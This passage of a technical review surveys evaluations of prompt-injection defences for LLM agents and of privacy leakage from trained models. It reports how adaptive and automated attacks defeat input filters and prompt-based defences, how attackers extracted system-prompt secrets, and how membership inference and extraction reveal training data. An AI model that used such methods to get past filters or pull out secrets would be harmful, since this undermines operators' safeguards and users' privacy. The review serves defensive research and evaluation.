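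With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the two strongest fixed attacks each succeeded about 42 per cent of the time without a defence and at most 0.2 per cent with DataFilter. When there was no attack, the share of user tasks completed fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent. The researchers estimated that the extra model added less than 0.6 seconds and 0.05 cents per task.

Wang and colleagues then tested DataFilter against adaptive attacks. Their handwritten injections, which addressed the filter directly, succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. The automated search used in "The Attacker Moves Second", supplied by one of that paper's main contributors, succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against an undefended agent and 93 per cent against the next best defence. Wang and colleagues call this attacker unrealistically well informed but a useful worst case, and acknowledge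 that DataFilter cannot withstand it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks to bypass ten detectors of adversarial images. An attacker who can fool a classifier can often adjust the image further until it also fools the detector. Carlini and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations later tested 12 defences for language models in "The Attacker Moves Second", published in October 2025. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

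Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed attacks, observed how well they worked and used the most promising ones to write the next.

- The gradient attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which words to change. The researchers consider it unreliable for text and used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
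- The search attack asks a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case. Against filters, it also received the filter's score for each attempt.
- The human attack was an online competition with over 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

Three of the defences changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99 per cent of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and 95 per cent against Prompt Sandwiching. RPO, which adds text to the prompt to protect against jailbreaks, failed 98 per cent of the time. Three other defences trained the model on examples of attacks, and attackers succeeded against them in 96 to 100 per cent of cases.

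Two defences relied on a test that the attacker did not know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attack success rate against MELON was 76 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

The remaining four defences were filters. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection, and the last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

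| Filter | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median tries before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many tasks. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly helped, even against the fixed attack. The filters also made the attacker's search longer, though 46 tries are still few if the attack is automated.

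The agent's own resistance can distort such tests. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter, while the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. A developer who tested a filter on that model with only the fixed attack would have given even a useless filter a perfect score.

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the human competitors in 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios and the competitors together succeeded in all 29, but this comparison favours the competitors, because as many as 500 people may have tried a scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

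Most individual human attempts failed. In one challenge with PromptGuard, between 1 and 24 per cent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. An operator who notices and blocks repeated attempts may therefore stop many attackers. However, three of the four filters are available to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy before attacking the real service.

The researchers chose 80 AgentDojo cases and gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They warn that their rates cannot be compared fairly between defences tested on different benchmarks. They still consider detectors useful as part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They found that combining several filters did not solve the problem.

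An attacker with much less information can still raise the attack success rate considerably. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revises an injection six times. It is told only whether the injection worked, not which defence is in use. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0 per cent for the fixed attack to 28.0 per cent for the automated one. Against DataFilter, it rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent.

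### Checking answers for a known secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested direct attacks by a chatbot's user. They put three secrets in the system prompt: an authentication token, a database access code and an escalation code. An automated attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten prompts, rewriting its best attempts after each round. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its optional safety filters switched off.

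The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or passages from its instructions. After 25 rounds, only the chatbot without a defence had revealed everything, so the defences looked fairly strong. The researchers then continued until the score reached 0.9, the score for all three secrets, or until round 500.

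| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a language model) | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Higher priority for the operator's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Exact check on outputs | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of the above together | Not in 500 rounds |

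The input filter failed first, even though its classifier used the same model as the chatbot. The main theorem about fast filters does not cover a filter this capable, but the attacker still fooled it easily. The order of the failures may be partly due to chance, since an adaptive attack can take a different path each time.

The ninth configuration combined every defence except the output check. Out of 5,000 attacks, 23 obtained fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name, but none obtained a secret. Combining weak defences therefore reduced the damage considerably.

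The output check was a short piece of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. The check is reliable because, like a search for banned phrases, it only compares the answer with known strings, so how the attacker persuaded the model to reveal them does not affect the result.

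Judging intent is much harder because an attacker can phrase a request in unlimited ways. The same words may also be honest or hostile, as with the e-mail about a travel refund. For example, a programmer might have a good reason to ask a chatbot to compare two configuration files, but an attacker might ask the same thing to make it print a hidden file.

The perfect score may overstate the protection, because the researchers used string matching both to block answers and to count leaks. If the chatbot had spelled out a token letter by letter or encoded it in Base64, the check would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not test multi-turn conversations, and several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

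The check also works only for secrets that the operator can list. In a clinic, giving a blood result to anyone but the patient it belongs to is a leak, so the code would need to identify who is asking. The check would also miss a false medical claim, which contains no secret string. For passwords and access codes, Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them out of the prompt and having a separate service use them on the model's behalf, so that the model cannot reveal them.

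### What filters cost legitimate users

The share of tasks an agent completes when not under attack shows only part of how much a filter reduces the agent's usefulness. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) also measured how many user tasks an agent completed while under attack. In one test, the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the injections imitated chat formatting.

PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate in this test from 46.19 to 0.24 per cent. However, the agent it protected completed only 16.19 per cent of user tasks under attack, compared with 31.90 per cent for an undefended agent. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 63.92 per cent, slightly more than the undefended agent. It completed fewer tasks under attack because the filter discarded the whole tool result whenever it found an injection, including the information needed for the task. This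 was the worst of five attacks for PromptGuard. Across all five, the protected agent completed an average of 25.52 per cent of tasks, compared with 44.48 per cent for the undefended agent.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can exploit this behaviour. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one crude type of injection succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time against undefended GPT-4o, which still completed 72.3 per cent of its user tasks, but with PromptGuard the agent completed only 29.5 per cent. In a clinic, somebody who can edit the opening-hours page could add an obvious injection and stop the assistant from telling patients when the clinic is open.

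Some filters reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even when nobody attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o on 76 tasks. A classifier lowered the attack success rate from 45.7 to 7.9 per cent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 67.1 to 42.1 per cent. This loss varies between experiments. PIGuard roughly halved the number of completed tasks in the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while He and colleagues found no loss with Qwen3-4B. The agents differed, and the filters may have handled flagged text differently.

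He et al. propose training the agent itself to ignore injections while still using the harmless text around them. Under the attack that reduced task completion to 16.19 per cent for the agent with PromptGuard, their trained agent completed 58.10 per cent of user tasks, and the attack succeeded 1.43 per cent of the time. Two automated adaptive attacks succeeded in at most 10 per cent of cases against the agents trained this way.

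Those adaptive attacks were fairly weak. They used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections and no instructions tailored to the defence. One succeeded only 17.5 per cent of the time against an undefended Llama model and 12.5 per cent against Meta-SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent against a larger model trained with the same method. The trained agents may be less secure against a stronger attacker than these results suggest.

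### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach is to assume that injections will reach the model and to limit what they can make the agent do. The simplest version is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model chooses the tools that the user's request needs, and the application withholds the others. If the user asks for a summary of her e-mails, the agent can read messages but not send them. An injected instruction to forward them then has no effect, however persuasive it is.

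In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a tool filter reduced the attack success rate to 6.5 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. *NOMOS* (2026) reports less favourable results from another AgentDojo test, where 11.8 per cent of attacks succeeded and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2 to 58.3 per cent. A tool filter chooses the available tools once for the whole task, so it may withhold one that turns out to be necessary. If the task requires sending an e-mail, the attacker can use the e-mail tool too.

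The system in *NOMOS* translates an organisation's written policies into rules and checks every tool call against them. None of 288 attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 8.3 percentage points. That drop corresponds to 4 of 48 runs, compared with 10 for the tool filter, so the comparison between the two rests on few runs. The attack was also fixed, although rephrasing an injection does not change which actions the rules allow, as with the monitors described earlier.

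CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to e-mail her blood result to the doctor named in a letter. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the patient's request. It writes a short program that finds the doctor's address in the letter, fetches the result and sends it.
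2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the letter and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against the operator's policies.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's whole record elsewhere, the planning model never sees it, so the program does not gain an extra step. The letter could still supply a false address for the step the patient requested. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models does not prevent this second attack, but the labels deal with it. Since the address came from the letter, a policy can stop the software from sending medical data to it.

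Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Ma and colleagues included CaMeL, and the table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o-mini. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to actions derived from the user's request, and ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can be traced to the user.

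| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
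| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive attack sometimes scores lower than the fixed one because the researchers required it to generate a new injection each time. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better. Several of the same researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be valuable.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 15 of 57 tasks, compared with 38 without a defence. A study by He and colleagues using Qwen3-4B found a much smaller drop, from 61.86 to 57.73 per cent of tasks completed, and 1.71 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded. That study used a different agent and included AgentDojo's office tasks, which Ma and colleagues left out, so the drop may depend heavily on the kind of task.

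*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) suggests that the performance loss will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. Results from Ma and colleagues only partly support this. CaMeL lowered performance by 40 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, but by 51 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which performed best of their five agents when undefended. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

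Two follow-up papers address gaps in the original design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the separation to systems in which several agents send one another messages. For example, if an e-mail agent's planning model treats a message from another agent as a trusted request, an injection in that message can change the plan. Before a plan runs, the system in *CaMeLoT* checks it against rules about the order in which actions may occur.

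The remaining difficulty is that some users want outside text to decide what the agent does. For example, a user may ask an assistant to carry out everything on a to-do list stored on a web page. Ma and colleagues found that filters were weakest on such requests. Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 17.3 per cent when the user specified the action in full. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which would also prevent it from carrying out the to-do list.

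On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3 per cent of tasks, and the attack success rate was 2.9 per cent. ROPE's rule restricts only sensitive values, so the agent can otherwise change its plan as it reads.

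## Experiments on what trained models leak

Researchers measure leakage much as they test filters, by attacking the model and counting successes. These experiments show what actual attacks reveal, while proofs about differential privacy (DP) give an upper limit on what any attack could.

### Three ways to measure a leak

The most direct test prompts a model with the start of a training passage and compares its continuation with the original. *VaultGemma* reports this test on Google's Gemma models, using about a million training samples, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the expected continuation. It counts exact matches and, separately, continuations that differ from the original by at most 10 per cent. A long match is unlikely to be chance, but the test misses text that a model would reproduce only after a different opening or many attempts.

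Membership inference detects fainter traces of a training record. A simple threshold on the model's error does not reliably separate memorised text from text that is easy to predict. A standard appointment reminder has a low error in almost any model, while a letter full of rare drug names may have a high error even in a model trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this with shadow models, also called reference models, only some of which are trained on the record. It fits one bell curve to the record's error in the models trained on it and another to its error in the rest, then calculates which curve better fits the target model's error on the record.

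Suppose the error on a patient's letter is normally distributed, averaging 1.8 in models trained with the letter and 2.2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. An error of 1.85 in the target model is then about 400 times as likely if the letter was in its training data as if it was not. The drawback is the computation required, since LiRA relies on hundreds of reference models, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

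The third method plants fake texts, called canaries, so that the auditor knows exactly which records were in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated 6,000 canaries and inserted a random 3,000 of them into a collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, on the collection. Each canary's score was how much this training raised its log-probability. The 3,000 canaries left out came from the same source, so their scores showed what to expect for texts the model had not been trained on.

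Like any membership inference attack, such an audit gives a lower bound on ε, but the number of canaries limits how high the bound can be. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 inserted canaries score above some threshold, and so do 3 of the 3,000 held-out ones. The true positive rate is 20 per cent and the false positive rate 0.1 per cent. If δ is negligible, the limit on membership inference implies

ε ≥ ln(0.20/0.001) ≈ 5.3

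However, with only three false alarms, chance could have noticeably affected the measured rate. Within 95 per cent confidence intervals, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.29 per cent and the true positive rate as low as 18.6 per cent, which gives a safer bound of ln(0.186/0.0029), or about 4.2. With this many canaries, even a perfect attack could not give a bound above about 6.7, because zero false alarms in 3,000 cases is still compatible with a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent.

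This calculation treats the guesses as independent, but canaries in the same training run can interfere with one another. An auditor can avoid this by training thousands of models, each with or without a single canary, but that takes far too much compute for a large language model. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that interfere less, but still finds that audits using one training run are weaker than audits using many.

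Audited bounds usually fall well short of the proven limit. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for training with a proven ε of 4, earlier audits typically reached about 1.3 using only the model's outputs and about 2.2 with access to its internals. Better canaries narrow the gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports bounds several times higher than earlier ones, though the improvement became unreliable at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. Part of the remaining gap may be real protection, since the proof also covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient.

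Mitchell and colleagues found that the choice of canary matters a great deal. The adapted model learned strings of random tokens poorly unless they appeared about 30 times, even though such strings seem the easiest to recognise. The best canaries came from prompting the original model to write e-mails at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. These texts were odd enough to stand out but ordinary enough for the model to learn. They also contained no private data, so the auditors could read them freely and insert them repeatedly to imitate a secret that several records share.

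The same study tested whether a company could avoid the leak by publishing only text that the adapted model had written. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 e-mails, trained a second model on them and searched that model for the original canaries. The second model leaked much less than the adapted model, but they could still detect canaries and complete some of them. They describe a clean audit as necessary but often not sufficient, and recommend DP training as well.

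### Averages and the most exposed record

Researchers often summarise a membership inference attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. An attack that identifies 20 per cent of training records with certainty and guesses about the rest scores only 0.6. An attack that is slightly better than chance on every record but certain of none can also score 0.6. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate distinguishes these two attacks, because it counts only the training records that an attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few outside records.

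That rate can still mislead when averaged over all records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 4 per cent of training images overall, but the rate for the most exposed image was 99.9 per cent. The vulnerable images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

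Aerni and colleagues showed how misleading an average can be by inventing a "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person was in the training data. Its average leakage falls towards zero as the dataset grows, even though that person's membership is always exposed. Real medical data can show the same pattern. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models by Moritz Knolle and colleagues in which the attack barely beat chance overall but inferred membership almost perfectly for some patients. These patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

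Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 deliberately mislabelled images and trained 64 models. Attacks succeeded about as often on these canaries as on the most exposed real image. Testing the 500 most exposed real images would have given a success rate of 63 per cent instead of 99.9, because very few images are as vulnerable as the worst one.

### Attacks on language models

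Membership inference works much better on fine-tuned language models than on pretrained ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often going over the same records several times. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (April 2026), Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues replaced handmade scoring rules with a trained classifier. They fine-tuned 10 public models on 3 text collections, so they knew which texts each model was fine-tuned on. For every token of a text, the classifier receives 154 numbers that describe the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its original version. It learns which differences indicate membership, and an attacker can then use it on new models without retraining it.

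The classifier's average AUC was 0.908 on seven standard transformer models not used to train it. It scored between 0.936 and 0.972 on three models with other designs, which suggests that changing a model's architecture offers no protection. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found 17.1 per cent of the training texts on the seven transformers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the best earlier method. These last two figures are rough because each combination of model and dataset had only 500 test texts from outside the training data (5 per cent of 10,000), so a rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to less than one false positive.

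In the earlier hospital example, 1,000 of a million candidates were in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the classifier finds 37.5 per cent of the training texts, so it would correctly flag 375 candidates and wrongly flag about 9,990. At 0.1 per cent it would correctly flag 171 and wrongly flag about 999, so about one accusation in seven would be correct. Most accusations can therefore be wrong even when the AUC is above 0.9, though an accusation is more likely to be correct if the attacker already had reason to suspect that patient.

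The attack needs the model's original checkpoint and the full list of token scores at every position. Both are available for models with public weights, but commercial services do not normally provide them. The attack is weaker when the original model already predicts a text well, as with Wikipedia passages, because fine-tuning then changes little. Ilić and colleagues did not test it on pretraining data.

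*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference on pretraining data. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on pretrained models, but many had compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, so an attack could score well by recognising newer text. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a web text collection. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

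For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed, and repeated passes over the data mattered more than size. The AUC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model to 0.797. Longer texts and those that appeared late in training were easier to detect.

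Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for the 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. The test used equal numbers of training and outside texts, which favours the attacker. If only one candidate in 100 had been a training text, about 2.4 per cent of the texts above the same cut-off would have been training texts.

None of the 713 texts could realistically be extracted. For the easiest one, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of obtaining the next 50. Membership inference and extraction therefore measure partly different things, and low success at one does not rule out success at the other. Researchers have extracted training text, including contact details, from both GPT-2 and a production chatbot using only prompts. Hayes and colleagues also report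 results only for models of up to 1 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

### A language model trained privately from the start

VaultGemma, the one-billion-parameter model pretrained with DP, guarantees ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text. Long documents are split across several sequences, and short ones share a sequence. Source sampling could also include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the standard group privacy theorem gives ε = 14, which offers almost no formal protection.

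The developers trained the model for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, using batches that averaged about 518,000 sequences to dilute the noise. They shortened the sequences to make such large batches feasible. Before the full run, they chose the model size, batch size and training length using scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's error from small experiments.

Ordinary scaling laws relate error to model size and the amount of training. Private training adds the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of model size and noise ratio, the developers trained seven models with different learning rates, fitted a parabola to their errors and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then trained models for five different numbers of steps T and fitted the curve

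L = E + A/T^α

where L is the error and E, A and α are constants estimated from the runs. The prediction for the full model was within 1 per cent of its actual error. Accurate planning is especially valuable here, because *VaultGemma* warns that the noise also makes training less stable.

The prompting test found no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every Gemma model trained without DP. The result adds little to the proof, but it helps to check the implementation, because a serious mistake in the code might have produced matches.

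The model's quality fell considerably. The table compares its scores, given as percentages of correct answers, with those of Gemma 3, a non-private model with the same number of parameters, and a 2019 version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
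| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. DP may not account for all of it, because the model used the data and recipe of the older Gemma 2. No larger language model seems to have been pretrained with DP since. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk from Google, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale.

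### Private training and false statements

The low TriviaQA score suggests a particular weakness with facts, which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues examined in detail in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The articles included 124 on AI and 231 on science that were written after GPT-J's training data ended. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens.

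Each model then wrote articles from the titles of real ones. A program split the text into single claims, and a language model checked each claim against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed, first for GPT-J and then for three models whose privacy protection, if any, was added during pretraining.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |
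| GPT-J, fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

DP during fine-tuning caused a loss of only 2.5 to 6 percentage points, but fine-tuning without DP had gained only 4 to 5 points. At ε = 8, the whole gain on AI articles disappeared. DP during pretraining caused a larger loss, about 9 to 11 points compared with Gemma 3. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was trained before the articles were written.

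Five graduate students also judged claims from 30 pairs of AI-written articles, each pair produced by models trained with and without DP at ε = 16. In the half with better automatic scores, they rated 51 per cent of the non-private model's claims as correct, compared with 43 per cent of the private model's. The private model's errors were often false claims stated confidently in place of facts it had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads a model's probabilities over more possible next words, which may make wrong ones more likely. They also found that private models often scored better on an ordinary measure of language quality while making more false claims.

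They then tested how often a fact must occur before a model learns it under private training, using GPT-2 and invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, but the trend fits the definition of DP, which limits how much the model can learn from any one record.

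The damage appears to be confined to new facts, since fine-tuning GPT-J with DP did not noticeably harm what it had learned in pretraining. A hospital might therefore use private fine-tuning to teach a model the style of its discharge letters, but it would be a poor way to teach the details of a rare treatment. Ramesh and colleagues did not test further training that encourages a model to admit uncertainty, which might reduce the harm.

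### Defences without a proof

These drawbacks are the main argument for empirical defences, which aim to stop realistic attacks without proving anything about all attacks. The proof covers an attacker who knows every record but one and sees every training step, and few real attackers know or see that much. Aerni and colleagues criticise how researchers test empirical defences but accept the principle of using them. They point out that engineers rely on ciphers such as AES without a proof of security, although slower systems offer one, and that many prefer unproven defences against adversarial examples because these keep models more accurate.

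One such defence is deduplication, the removal of repeated passages from the training data. It should help because the experiments with extra passes suggest that repeated text is easier to detect and reproduce. Deduplication also adds no noise to training, but it cannot protect a record that occurs only once and is so unusual that the model memorises it anyway.

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that when developers use it or start from a model trained on other data, LiRA loses much of its advantage and the model's accuracy does not suffer. LiRA's precision, the share of records it flags as training data that really were, falls further when the attacker has to set thresholds from reference models and when few of the candidates were in the training data.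 The paper concludes that these ordinary practices can provide strong empirical protection, but LiRA's scores still rank records usefully, so some people may remain more exposed than the averages suggest.

Aerni and colleagues tested that possibility on five other defences. They adapted the attack to each defence and planted canaries that imitated the records it left most exposed. HAMP, for example, hides membership by replacing the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA found only 2.1 per cent of training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. An attack that ignored the scores and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 slightly altered copies of each image found almost three times as many.

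Another defence trains the final model only on synthetic images, not the private ones. When tested on all images, it appeared to be one of the most private of the five defences, but the attack found 72.2 per cent of the canaries. A third, SELENA, teaches the final model about each image using only models that were not trained on that image. The attack found 13.8 per cent of mislabelled canaries. When half of the test images had a near-identical twin in the data, this rate rose to 52.7 per cent, because the wrong label leaked through the twin. Duplicates can therefore defeat a defence that treats each record correctly on its own.

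The best defence that Aerni and colleagues compared was DP-SGD tuned to 88 per cent accuracy, which used so little noise that its privacy guarantee was meaningless (ε above 3,000). HAMP, the best of the other five, leaked about ten times as much and was slightly less accurate. A developer who cannot achieve a meaningful ε may still benefit from clipping and noise, but should describe the result as an empirical defence.

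TRAP, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tries to penalise only the part of learning that is specific to individual records. The developer splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. A second model, which the developer will release, trains on the other half. For each token, let p be the probability that this second model gives to the correct token, and r the probability that the reference gives to it. The training error for the token is

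−log p + w · max(0, log p − log r − t)

where w sets the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold, normally zero. If both models have learned from many patients that a certain symptom suggests a certain diagnosis, p and r are about equal and there is no penalty. If p is 0.9 for a digit of one patient's phone number and r is 0.1, the difference in logarithms is 2.2, and the penalty pushes p down. Nobody needs to mark which words are sensitive.

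If every token in a passage of L tokens stays below the threshold t, the passage is at most e^(Lt) times as likely under the released model as under the reference. This resembles the DP guarantee, but it compares only two particular models, and the penalty discourages tokens from exceeding the threshold without ruling it out.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first studied which training choices increase memorisation during fine-tuning. Memorisation kept rising after error on unseen data stopped improving, until the model had trained for about ten times as long. It was also greater with smaller datasets and higher learning rates. Stopping training when error on unseen data was lowest removed much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare secrets. In one test, they mixed a few records containing unguessable numbers into a large set of easy ones. While the model was still improving on the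 easy records, it trained repeatedly on the rare ones, whose numbers it could only memorise.

They then compared TRAP with more than a dozen alternatives on student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications and medical cases with made-up patient identifiers. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. Most regularisation methods hardly reduced memorisation. TRAP brought it close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of quality. In the test with rare numbers, error rose by only a few thousandths. LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, also performed well compared with the other methods on the essays, where combining it with TRAP worked best.

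DP reached the same low level of memorisation only after losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the results of Aerni and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Aerni and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, with heavily tuned DP-SGD and attacks designed for each defence. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned language models and used fixed scores that were not adapted to the defence. They acknowledge that they have not tested TRAP against an attacker who trains their own reference models. Some of their tests had only about twenty secrets, so small differences between defences mean little. TRAP's results are promising but provisional, because several of the defences that Aerni and colleagues broke had looked similarly strong before somebody adapted the attack.

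## Input filters in live products

Because attacks are rare in live traffic, most of a filter's alarms can be false, as in the clinic example. Operators of large services have published some figures on how they reduce these false alarms and how many attacks still succeed.

### Rare attacks among many requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. It catches 99 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 50 harmless requests for each attack it blocks. If reviewers instead spend two minutes on each alarm, checking one day's alarms takes about 21 people a full eight-hour day.

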